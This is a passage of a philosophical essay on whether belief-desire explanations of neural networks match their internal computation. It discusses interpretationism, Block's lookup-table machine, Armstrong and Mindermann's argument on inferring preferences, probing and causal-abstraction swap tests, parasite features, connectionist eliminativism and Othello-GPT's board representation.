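The method doesn't examine the model's internal workings. A capable model might form one estimate of the risk and use it for every decision, or it might equally weigh the patient's age and blood pressure afresh for each prompt, in a slightly different way each time. A single number would predict the answers well in either case. The prompts also told the models to write out their reasoning first, so they could have worked out a probability in words and compared it with the threshold. Smolin and Wilder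 leave open whether a belief needs any particular kind of inner state, and their results cover only one-off decisions about a yes-or-no question. For an interpretationist, these results are enough to say that the best models have beliefs about these patients.

### A machine that looks up every answer

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that could hold an intelligent conversation for an hour without thinking. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible typed conversations is finite. Programmers store every one in which one party's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person answers, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

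Block thinks this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking in advance. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. The play looks brilliant until we learn how the player does it. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. The system doesn't have to produce it the way people do, though, and Block would call Martians with quite different minds intelligent.

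His argument is about intelligence, but it raises the same difficulty for beliefs. We could predict the machine's replies by ascribing Aunt Bertha's beliefs to it. But suppose one person gets the reply "take an umbrella" and another gets "cancel the picnic." Each reply is a separate entry in the list, so no state that means "it will rain" helps to produce both.

Nobody could build a table that stores an answer to every possible input. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A small table is possible, though. One that stored GPT-5.6 Terra's 8,000 answers about 500 kidney patients would do exactly as well on those patients as Terra did. Unlike Terra, it would have no answers for a 501st patient, which is a good reason to think that Terra isn't a table. A network that handles far more inputs than it could store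 answers for has to compute its answers somehow, but this doesn't show whether the computation involves anything like a belief.

Interpretationists can accept that Block's machine has beliefs. As Lederman and Mahowald explain the view, beliefs depend on patterns in a system's behaviour as a whole and need no particular counterpart inside it. The view also doesn't tie beliefs to intelligence, so an interpretationist can still agree with Block that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster.

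This reply is consistent, but on this view "The machine said that because it believes it will rain" would be true without explaining how the machine got from the question to the answer. So even if interpretationism is correct, proving that a network has beliefs in this sense would not settle whether a belief-desire explanation is faithful to the network's computation.

Some philosophers sympathetic to Dennett require more than successful prediction. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, but not as what makes it one. On this view, the stance's success with Block's machine is misleading evidence. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes that a physical system has a pattern to the extent that a short program could translate the system's states into that pattern. Block's machine would probably do badly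 by this standard, because a program that translated its place in the list into Aunt Bertha's current beliefs would need to contain much of her psychology.

### Different beliefs, same behaviour

Suppose a woman takes her umbrella whenever the probability she assigns to rain, multiplied by how much she would mind getting wet, exceeds the nuisance of carrying it, which is 3. One morning she takes it. She may think the probability is 0.5 and mind getting wet at 10, or she may think it is 0.25 and mind at 20. Her choices can reveal only the product of her belief and her desire, which is 5 in both cases. Making the umbrella heavier wouldn't help us decide between them, because in either case she would carry it as long as the nuisance was below 5.

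The philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson held that rival interpretations can fit all the evidence an interpreter could have equally well. Davidson didn't find this troubling, and compared such interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks the disagreement can be more serious. In his example, Brown and Jones both predict a woman called Ella well by ascribing different beliefs and desires to her, but only Brown predicts that she will kill herself. If she does, Jones can count it as one of the errors he always expected to make, just as Brown does when he wrongly predicts what she orders for dinner. If their overall records are equally good, Dennett holds that no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella really believes.

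Dennett admits that someone who examined Ella's brain closely enough might have foreseen her death. This matters a great deal if we care about the rare case, because two interpretations with equally good records can differ greatly in how useful they are to someone who wants to prevent a suicide.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises this problem for "thought logging", which Chalmers (2025) proposed in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Thought logging means keeping a running record of the most relevant things an AI system believes, wants and so on. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires fit the system equally well, there may be no single correct record. The abstract concludes that we have to either give up interpretationism or justify stricter limits on what counts as a good interpretation.

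We can attribute beliefs and desires more strictly by considering more evidence. Chalmers notes that Davidson's interpreter may use only a person's behaviour, while David Lewis's may use every physical fact about the person. For a network, those facts would include the weights and activations. The extra evidence can rule out some interpretations but may still leave more than one.

### Why the simplest explanation may not help

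When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often pick the simplest. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that this doesn't work for preferences. They split an agent into a reward function *R*, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour. A pair fits the agent if *p*(*R*) = π, where π is what the agent would do in every situation. They assume the observer already knows all of π, so watching the agent for longer wouldn't help to choose between pairs that fit.

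Any reward function will fit a system's behavior, given a suitable planner. We would say that a program that plays chess well wants to win and is good at choosing moves. But it could also want to lose and be so bad at pursuing this goal that it always picks the move that serves it least. It could also want nothing and make the same moves anyway, or want, in each position, exactly the move it makes.

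Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it. Turning "wants to win and plays well" into "wants to lose and plays terribly" takes little more than two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. Descriptions in which the agent wants nothing, or wants to do exactly what it does, are among the simplest because they contain hardly anything beyond the behaviour. The argument depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable", but it is hard to see how a natural choice would avoid these results.

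Interpretationists can rule out the program that wants to lose, because their definition assumes that the system is rational. The program that wants exactly the moves it makes is harder to rule out, because it is perfectly rational. A fair objection is that this desire is useless for prediction, since we would have to know the move before we could know what the program wanted. Zerilli's parole network, which wants only to do what it does, has much the same kind of desire.

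Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can't tell us which assumptions to make about what is rational and what is a mistake. They don't conclude that we can never know what anyone wants, since people who share these assumptions regularly agree about each other's aims. The less rational a system is, the more our conclusions about what it wants depend on these assumptions. If a weak language model gives an event a 60% chance and then turns down a bet on it at 2 to 1, it may have made a mistake, or it may dislike risk. Smolin and Wilder mention risk aversion as a possible reason for their models' reluctance to bet, but don't say whether the reluctance is rational.

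### Telling the model what to want

We could find out more about the woman with the umbrella by offering her a bet that wins two points if it rains and loses one if it doesn't. If she thinks the probability of rain is 0.5, she can expect to gain half a point and should accept. If she thinks it is 0.25, she can expect to lose a quarter of a point and should decline. How much she minds getting wet no longer matters, because the bet gives her a different goal, winning points.

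Smolin and Wilder do the same by stating the payoffs in the prompt. When a model accepts a four-point bet on one patient and declines it on another, the payoffs are identical, so the most natural explanation is that it considers the disease more likely in one patient than in the other. Changing the payoffs for the same patient then shows whether the model adjusts its decisions to the goal it has been given.

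Varying the stakes can also help distinguish belief from acceptance. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that people sometimes *accept* a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer may assume that a client is innocent. Acceptance changes with what is at stake, while belief should change only with the evidence. They doubt that researchers can tell the two apart with current methods of reading a model's activations, and think researchers need to watch how the model behaves across many situations. The kidney prompts are a modest example of this approach, since one *z* per patient predicted the strongest models' decisions well at every level of stakes.

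The experiment shows much less about desires. The prompt supplied the goal in 12 of the 13 decisions, so a good prediction shows at most that the model pursues goals it is given. Only the plain decision left the model to decide how to weigh a missed disease against a needless test. The experiment doesn't test what the model would aim at over a long task with no stated payoffs.

Even the model's beliefs can't be completely determined from its decisions. Suppose *z* for a patient is 0.5, and the model's decisions fit the stated costs perfectly. The model may believe there is a 50% chance of disease and use the costs in the prompt, or it may believe the chance is 25% and treat a missed case as three times as bad as the prompt specifies. A 25% chance means odds of 1 to 3, and multiplying by three makes them even, the same as for a 50% chance. The two models would therefore make the same choice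 at every ratio of costs. They would still agree after new evidence, because a test result that doubled the odds for one would double them for the other.

The model's report of 50% favours the simpler reading, but a doctor who dreads missing a disease might exaggerate the risk to get patients tested. An observer can decide between the two readings only by assuming that the model reports its estimates sincerely and values outcomes according to the given payoffs, or by finding evidence inside the network of an estimate that stays at 25% while the model reports 50%.

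## What would show that an explanation matches the computation?

To learn whether a model puts the chance of disease at 25% or 50%, researchers would have to find the estimate inside the network. Chalmers wants them to be able to do this routinely. His proposed thought log would come from a separate system that reads an AI system's computation. In his simple sample, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning, a judgment (80% confident) that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A fuller log would also link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it and to the activations responsible for it.

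A list of a system's active concepts would not show what it believes or wants. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew which statement it was representing, we would still need to know whether the system believes it, aims to make it true, or is only supposing it for the sake of argument. Chalmers admits that no broad and reliable technique for telling these possibilities apart exists yet, and expects the work to take decades.

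### What activations carry and what they do

Chalmers draws two tests from philosophers' theories of what mental states are about. Under the information test, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with. For example, a neuron in the visual system represents an edge at a certain angle if it fires when such an edge is in view. Under the use test, what a state represents depends on what it leads the system to do. If strengthening an activation makes a system talk about cats or look for them, that is some evidence that the activation represents cats.

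Researchers usually apply the information test with a probe. They run many pictures through a network, save the activations from one layer, and label each set according to whether the picture showed a cat. Then they train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. If the classifier does well on new pictures, the activations carry the information. To apply the use test, researchers intervene by changing some activations while the network is running. They then let the later layers finish and see what happens to the output.

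A small network shows why neither test is enough. It takes three inputs, *p*, *q* and *r*, each 0 or 1, and outputs *p* XOR *q* XOR *r*. XOR gives 1 if two values differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose someone explains the output by saying that the network first forms a view about whether *p* and *q* differ (*B* = *p* XOR *q*), and then compares that view with *r* to get the output (*B* XOR *r*).

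A probe can find *B* in a network that never computes it. If the activations contain *p* and *q* separately, a probe with a hidden layer can compare them and get *B* right every time. Researchers argued for years about how powerful a probe should be, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) say in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the field never settled the question. A probe that can only add up weighted activations could not compare *p* and *q*, but it would still find *B* in a unit that computes *p* XOR *q* and has no connection to the output.

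An intervention alone is ambiguous for a different reason. Suppose the network has one unit for *B* and one for *r*, and the output depends on both. Flipping either unit flips the output, so these effects alone don't show which unit is about *p* and *q*. To find out, one would have to check which inputs turn each unit on. Chalmers finds that the philosophical theories have similarly complementary strengths. Theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while theories based on use handle abstract concepts better but often leave several interpretations open.

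### Four conditions for calling a state a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions that an inner state should meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. They look inside the model partly because they think its behaviour offers too little evidence, since a language model only produces text and can't receive the payoff from a bet. Smolin and Wilder have since used betting prompts to show that behaviour can provide more evidence than that.

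*Accuracy* means that what a probe reads from the state should mostly be true, at least on questions where the model ought to know the answer. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does well, and a state that is usually wrong couldn't do that. But researchers can measure accuracy only on settled questions, where truth coincides with many other properties, such as being widely believed or easy to check online. One set of probes scored over 80% on common facts, but between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not".

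*Coherence* means that the state should label a sentence and its paraphrases the same way, as true or false, and label the sentence's negation the opposite way. Its label for a combination, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French", should also fit its labels for the parts. Researchers can check this without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't assign high probability to both "it is even" and "it is odd". Again, the condition is too weak by itself, because a state that tracks what most Westerners believe could also pass, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out.

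*Uniformity* means that the same way of reading the network's state should work for cities, numbers and job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein say they include this condition for the investigator's benefit, because it would let people read a model's beliefs on questions they can't answer themselves. It matters less for explaining a single output. For example, if a parole network recorded the seriousness of thefts in one set of units and the seriousness of assaults in another, the explanation "it took the offence to be serious" could still be true in both cases.

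*Use* means that the model relies on the state as one relies on a belief when working out what to write. In Herrmann and Levinstein's imagined example, someone about to go out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers push the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state. But it is generally hard to know what change to expect. An honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs but write very different things, so testing for a belief requires some idea of the model's goal.

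### Copying a value from one input to another

A state that meets all four conditions is only one part of an explanation. The explanation also claims that the network reached its output by certain steps, and *causal abstraction* is a way to test that claim. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to say when a physical system carries out a given algorithm. The researcher writes the explanation as a simple model and matches each of its variables to some part of the network. The model is an abstraction of the network if setting its variables always has the same effect as setting the matching parts of the network.

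Researchers usually run a swap test. They choose a variable in the simple model, such as *B*, and pair it with the activations that supposedly correspond to it. This pairing is called an alignment. Then they take two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. In the simple model, they calculate the output for the base after replacing only the value of *B* with its value for the source. In the network, they copy the aligned activations from the source run into the base run and let the later layers compute the output. They repeat this for many pairs of inputs.

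If *f* is the rule that gives *B* from an input, and *g* is the rule that gives the output from an input and a value of *B*, the simple model's output after the swap is *g*(base, *f*(source)). The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is

(number of pairs where the network's output after the swap equals *g*(base, *f*(source))) ÷ (number of pairs tested)

Suppose two networks both output *p* XOR *q* XOR *r*. Network 1 computes *p* XOR *q* in one unit and then compares the result with *r*. Network 2 computes *q* XOR *r* in one unit and then compares the result with *p*. They give the same output for all eight inputs, so no test of their ordinary behaviour can distinguish them. According to the explanation, the system first computes *B* = *p* XOR *q*, and we align *B* with the one intermediate unit in each network. The base input is (0, 0, 0) and the source input is (1, 0, 0).

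| | Copied from the source | Kept from the base | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | *B* = 1 XOR 0 = 1 | *r* = 0 | 1 |
| Network 1 | *p* XOR *q* = 1 XOR 0 = 1 | *r* = 0 | 1 |
| Network 2 | *q* XOR *r* = 0 XOR 0 = 0 | *p* = 0 | 0 |

Eight possible bases and eight possible sources make 64 pairs. Network 1's output after a swap matches the explanation's prediction on all 64. Network 2's output matches on 32, or 50%, which is what random guessing would score on average. The explanation predicts (source *p*) XOR (source *q*) XOR (base *r*), while network 2 outputs (base *p*) XOR (source *q*) XOR (source *r*). These are equal only when *p* XOR *r* is the same for the base as for the source, which is true of half the pairs. If the explanation had been that the system first compares *q* and *r*, network 2 would have scored 100% and network 1 50%.

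The difference appears only because the explanation includes an intermediate step. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) fit LIME into the same theory by giving the simple model two variables, an input and an output. Such an explanation would score 100% on both networks. Explanatory faithfulness, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it, requires the network's activations to match the explanation's intermediate values. The swap test also requires those activations to have the right effects.

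In these toy networks a single unit holds the intermediate value, but real networks usually spread a quantity over many units. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. The natural explanation is that the network first judges each pair separately. Researchers found no set of individual units that passed the swap test for this explanation, but they did find an alignment after rotating the axes used to measure the activations. Similarly, one can describe a hiker's position by distances north and east or by distances north-east and north-west. To swap a quantity that lies along a diagonal, researchers convert the activations to the new axes, replace one coordinate and convert back.

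Scores on real networks are rarely exactly 100%, which makes it harder to say when a system has a false belief. Suppose the intermediate unit in network 1 gives 1 instead of 0 when *p* and *q* are both 1. The explanation "*B* = *p* XOR *q*" now scores 75%, because the swap fails whenever the source has *p* = *q* = 1. But the explanation "*B* = *p* OR *q*" scores 100%, because the unit gives 1 whenever at least one input is 1. We could therefore say that the network is sometimes mistaken about whether its inputs differ, or that it is always right about whether at least one of them is 1. If we always choose the explanation with the higher score, we will never find an error, since we can describe any error as a correct application of a stranger rule. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two reasons for preferring the less accurate explanation. The larger system may treat the odd case as a mistake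 and tend to correct it, or the simpler explanation may predict better in new situations.

### When any explanation fits

The swap test depends on the alignment, and a sufficiently complicated alignment can make almost any explanation pass. Network 3 has two intermediate units. Unit *D* computes *p* XOR *q* but has no connection to the output. Unit *A* computes *p* XOR *q* XOR *r* directly from the inputs, and the output copies *A*. If we align *B* with *D* and copy *D*'s value from source to base, the output never changes, and the explanation scores 50%.

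But we can also describe the two units by the values of *D* and *D* XOR *A*. No information is lost, because these two values determine *A*. Since *D* XOR *A* always equals *r*, the new description contains exactly what the explanation needs, values for *B* and *r*. With the same base and source as before, both units are 0 in the base run, so *D* XOR *A* is 0. We set *D* to 1, its value in the source run, and keep *D* XOR *A* at 0. Converting back gives *D* = 1 and *A* = 1, so the output is 1, as the explanation predicts. This works for all 64 pairs, although *D* has no effect on the output, because changing *D* while keeping *D* XOR *A* fixed also changes *A*, which does affect the output.

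Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a circuit built in a similar way, and acknowledge a strong intuition that it doesn't really run the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where each of the explanation's variables is in the network.

Sutter and colleagues proved that the problem is general. Their theorem covers networks that solve the task, are large enough to fit the algorithm's steps, and take inputs that could in principle be numbered, as texts can. Each layer must also keep enough information to identify the input exactly, and for each possible output, some setting of the layer's activations must produce it. For any such network and any algorithm for the task, some reversible map between activations and variables gives a score of 100%. Roughly, this is because if the activations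 identify the input, a complicated enough map can compute what the algorithm would do with that input, and then pick activations that produce the right output. The theorem doesn't apply to Network 2, because it keeps only *p* and *q* XOR *r*, which aren't enough to recover all three inputs, but real networks rarely discard information so cleanly.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one experiment, small language models from the Pythia family had to complete stories. In one story, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the answer should be "Juana". The explanation had a single variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a complicated map, the explanation scored close to 100% even on models that had random weights and couldn't do the task, because the map itself had learned to do it. In another experiment, with the two pairs of objects, a complicated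 map scored over 80% on an untrained network.

A map can be hard to find even when it exists. For the task with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues also tried an explanation in which the network copies the first object and works out the answer from there. The theorem guarantees a perfect map for this explanation too, but their training method never got much above 50%.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion. They say that a network does, in a minimal sense, carry out every algorithm that can be matched to it, because the map between them provides a way to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that all such matches are explanatory. Their use of "carry out" seems reasonable, but a faithful belief-desire explanation needs more than this minimal sense, because otherwise a network with random weights would have whatever beliefs a researcher wanted to find.

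### Simpler maps and harder tests

The most common remedy is to allow only simple maps, usually rotations or other linear ones, which work by adding up weighted activations. This restriction makes sense because the next layer of a network also starts by adding up weighted activations, so it can easily use anything a linear map can extract. In Sutter and colleagues' mango experiment, the scores with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training, though they sometimes exceeded it. But a linear map will miss a variable that a network stores in some other way, and researchers have found small networks that do this.

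Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start *Parasite Features* with a thought experiment about a language model that writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. The model also has an added unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but its output connects to nothing. A linear map can combine this idle unit with the activations that control the verb. Copying "woman" into a sentence about a man then changes "is" to "are", as if the model chose its verbs by gender. They call such a combination a *parasite feature*. They also trained a map of this kind on a Pythia model with a billion weights and no added unit, and the swap worked there too.

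The explanation about gender was implausible, but a parasite can also support a plausible one. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, gets 99.1% of two-digit sums right, perhaps by keeping track of whether to carry a one, as children learn to do at school. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 = 29 into 27 + 64 = 91, which does involve a carry, should change the answer to 81. Rotations alone could not produce this result reliably, but a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates could. When the researchers deleted those two coordinates from the model's activations, it still got 98.8% of sums right, so it hardly needed them. This isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes make up for a missing part. But the researchers could also use the same carry information to shift the answers by amounts other than ten, which suggests that the map, rather than the model,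 connected the carry to the answer.

Deleting unit *D* would also have shown that network 3's answers don't depend on it, since the network still gets all of them right. By contrast, network 1 gets only half of its answers right if we fix its *p* XOR *q* unit at 0.

One could restrict the maps further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which compares explanations of different networks, allows only linear maps that never increase the length of an activation vector. This limit might block some parasites, since building one can involve stretching a small difference in one direction into a large one in another. It couldn't block all of them, because *Parasite Features* also proves that, under stricter conditions, a pure rotation can produce one.

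Another remedy is to test the alignment on inputs unlike those used to find it. Sutter and colleagues' complicated maps did well on new sentences, but failed when those sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. A map that had found the model's own record of the order of the names should have worked for new names too. Geiger, Harding and Icard emphasize this kind of test most. If a child decides whether two faces match by comparing them, the same method should work for two arrows. If a model checks whether a price lies between two limits, it shouldn't matter whether the price is in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. They cite experiments in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle such changes.

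Testing an explanation on new kinds of input is a good way to catch a map that has memorised its examples. It is probably less good at catching a parasitic map, which links abilities that the network doesn't itself connect. For example, if a model reliably distinguishes men from women and reliably responds to a push towards plural verbs, a map that joins the two may keep working for new nouns. An explanation is much better supported if it uses a simple map, passes on new kinds of input and cites activations the network needs than if it only has a high score.

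### Testing a belief together with a goal

A belief-desire explanation needs at least two variables, one for the belief and one for the goal, and the action must depend on both. Chalmers regards this as close to the definition of belief and desire. On his view, a system will tend to do what would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true.

A hypothetical robot receives a message saying whether a parcel is in the left or the right room, and an order either to fetch the parcel or to avoid it. The explanation has a variable *B* for where the robot believes the parcel is and a variable *G* for its goal. If the goal is to fetch the parcel, the robot enters the room given by *B*, and otherwise it enters the other room. In the base run, the parcel is on the left and the order is to fetch it, so the robot goes left. In the source run, the parcel is on the right and the order is to avoid it, so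 the robot also goes left.

| Copied from the source | *B* | *G* | Room the explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Left | Fetch | Left |
| *B* only | Right | Fetch | Right |
| *G* only | Left | Avoid | Right |
| Both | Right | Avoid | Left |

Suppose the robot's network held only a finished decision, "go left", at the layer under study. Copying that decision from one run to the other would leave the robot going left every time, so the results could not match the two middle rows. To match all four rows, the network must represent the location and the goal separately before combining them.

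The table alone doesn't show which variable is the belief, because copying either one has the same effect. A source that differs from the base only in the parcel's location would distinguish them. Copying *B* should then send the robot to the other room, and copying *G* should change nothing. A belief should also serve more than one goal. If the robot can paint the door of the parcel's room or tell someone where the parcel is, copying *B* should change which door it paints and where it says the parcel is. A researcher could find the alignment using the orders to fetch and avoid, then test it on the orders to paint and tell.

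A similar experiment could help show whether the model that reports a 50% chance of disease believes that figure, or believes 25% and gives missed cases extra weight. Suppose researchers find activations that hold the model's probability estimates in general, for coins as well as diseases. They could replace its estimate for the disease with its estimate for one fair coin landing heads, which should be 50%, and leave its goals unchanged. If its decisions about the patient stay the same, its original estimate was probably 50%. If they stay the same only when the researchers copy in the estimate for two coins both landing heads, it was probably 25%. This test requires the uniformity that Herrmann and Levinstein ask for, because it would fail if the model stored probabilities for diseases and coins differently.

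Goals are harder to look for than beliefs. To train a probe for the parcel's location, a researcher labels each run with the true location. Chalmers points out that no such independent labels exist for a system's goals. The robot's orders can serve as labels only if the robot adopts the goals it receives, which is part of what a researcher would want to find out.

Another difficulty is that Zerilli's parole network has the same goal for every prisoner, so no run contains a different goal to copy into another. Chalmers suggests that a network's weights hold lasting attitudes of this kind, while its activations hold the attitudes active at the moment. The belief that serious offenders reoffend would be in the weights too. In a simple model of the network, that belief would be the rule by which one variable, the seriousness of the offence, raises another, the risk, rather than a variable itself.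 A swap test could check that rule by copying "serious offence" from one prisoner's run into another's and seeing whether the score rises as the rule predicts. The test could not check the desire to score accurately, because the simple model would make the same predictions without that desire.

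## Do networks contain states that work as beliefs?

The imaginary robot has one state that holds the parcel's location, so a researcher can change that state without changing anything else. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue that some networks contain no such separate states. They add that if human memory works like those networks, beliefs do not exist.

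On their reading of common sense, beliefs are separate states, each with its own meaning and effects. Someone can lose one belief and keep the rest, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Someone can also have two beliefs that each support a conclusion, but use only one of them to reach it. For example, Inspector Clouseau hears the butler claim to have spent the evening at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would be enough to conclude that the butler is lying, and on the common-sense view there is a fact about whether Clouseau used one, the other or both.

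### Sixteen statements in one set of weights

To illustrate the alternative, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to judge 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had 16 inputs, eight for the animal and eight for the feature, followed by four hidden units and a single output. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for all ten true statements and below 0.1 for all six false ones. The network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", which were not in its training, so it had done more than memorise the list.

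If a system stores each statement as a separate entry, we can find the entry for "Dogs have fur" and check whether the system looked it up. Network A has only 68 weights and five constants. Each answer depends on many of these numbers, and each number affects the answers to many statements. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the network's representation of a particular statement played a part in a given answer.

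Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same 16 statements plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed throughout, and no part of Network B stood for the extra statement. Both networks had stored the information that dogs have fur, but they could find nothing in the weights that all such networks would share. A scientist who described networks only by their weights would have no reason to group these two together.

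They argue only that if human memory turns out to work like this, then beliefs do not exist, just as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things, does not exist. In 1990 they thought it was too early to tell whether it does work like this.

### Spread out, but still a cause

Egan (1995) objects in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that even if no identifiable part of Network A represents "Dogs have fur", the representation could still have effects, unless a state has to be in one place to be a cause. Ramsey and colleagues give no argument that it does. Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as one thing with a distinct effect. The gene causes the disease even if a biochemist finds nothing special about the complicated structure that makes it up.

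The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Beyond Eliminativism* (1989), had already argued that a good high-level description can group mechanisms that have little in common physically. "Clock", for example, covers both pendulum and quartz devices. "Believes that dogs have fur" might group Networks A and B in the same way, and Clark considers such a grouping legitimate as long as it is interesting and useful.

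These are good replies to the claim that there are no beliefs. They are also consistent with the swap tests, in which a variable can correspond to a direction across many units. But they show only that a spread-out state *could* be a belief. If we said the two networks believe that dogs have fur only because of their answers, and neither contained a state matching that belief, Dennett could still accept the belief, but an explanation that cited it would be unfaithful.

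Clark later proposed a way to tell which belief caused an action without finding any separate part of the network. Under this proposal, as Stich describes it in *Do True Believers Exist?*, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and phones for help would not have phoned without believing there had been a crash, but would still have phoned without believing that cats have fur. Stich objects that the test fails for Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion using the belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause.

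Researchers could solve this problem in a network by blocking the state about the train while keeping the activations about the hotel exactly as they were in the original run. If the conclusion disappeared, that would show the state about the train had produced it. But they would have to find the activations for each belief, which Clark's test was meant to make unnecessary.

Stich also came to doubt that anyone could infer "there are no beliefs" from "common sense is wrong about beliefs". The planets exist even though Ptolemy was badly wrong about them. Whether a word still refers to something after the theory behind it fails depends on how reference works, and Stich thinks there is no correct theory of reference for cases like belief. On this view, "there are no beliefs" is probably neither true nor false. It is more useful to ask what states a particular network has and what they do.

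Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, presented a network of their own as a counterexample to the original argument. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. The strength of the counterexample depends on whether the parts that act separately are also truly distributed. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that networks like their own might store statements separately in some way that nobody had noticed. They also conceded that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but they left it to their critics to find one.

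### A record of the Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play, and it learned to predict the next move from the moves so far. It never received a picture of the board or a statement of the rules, and nothing in its input showed that C4 is next to B4.

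On new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a version without any games that open at C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, which memorised games can't explain. The network might have been keeping track of the board, or it might have learned many shortcuts that map lists of moves to legal next moves.

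Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% of squares at the network's best layer, but at least 25% on an untrained network, so they can't have been computing the board by themselves. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares even on the trained network.

Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, while the earlier linear probes had been trained to detect the disc's colour. A black disc is "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" when White is. To get the colour, a probe has to combine the disc's owner with whose turn it is, which is an XOR that no linear probe can compute. Linear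 probes trained to detect "mine", "yours" or "empty" were over 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer onwards.

The finding holds for more than one network design. Hazineh and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, could read the board from a version with a single layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all had learned the board's layout.

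The network also uses the record to predict moves. Li and colleagues picked a square, such as E6, and adjusted the activations until the probe classified the disc there as black instead of white. They repeated this at every later layer, because those layers also draw on unaltered activations from earlier moves. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to that board. Nanda and colleagues got the same control over its moves by adding or subtracting a vector.

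### One rule or hundreds of patterns?

A unit in the second layer shows how the network may update its record of the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that earlier researchers had matched this unit to the rule that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 should be marked as the opponent's. This rule is much narrower than the rules in a guide to Othello, and it doesn't always hold.

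Singh and colleagues looked for similar rules throughout the network. For each unit, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how active the unit would be. In the sixth layer, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 units. One such unit might respond when a certain square is empty, the next square on the diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the one beyond it holds the player's own, which makes the empty square a legal move.

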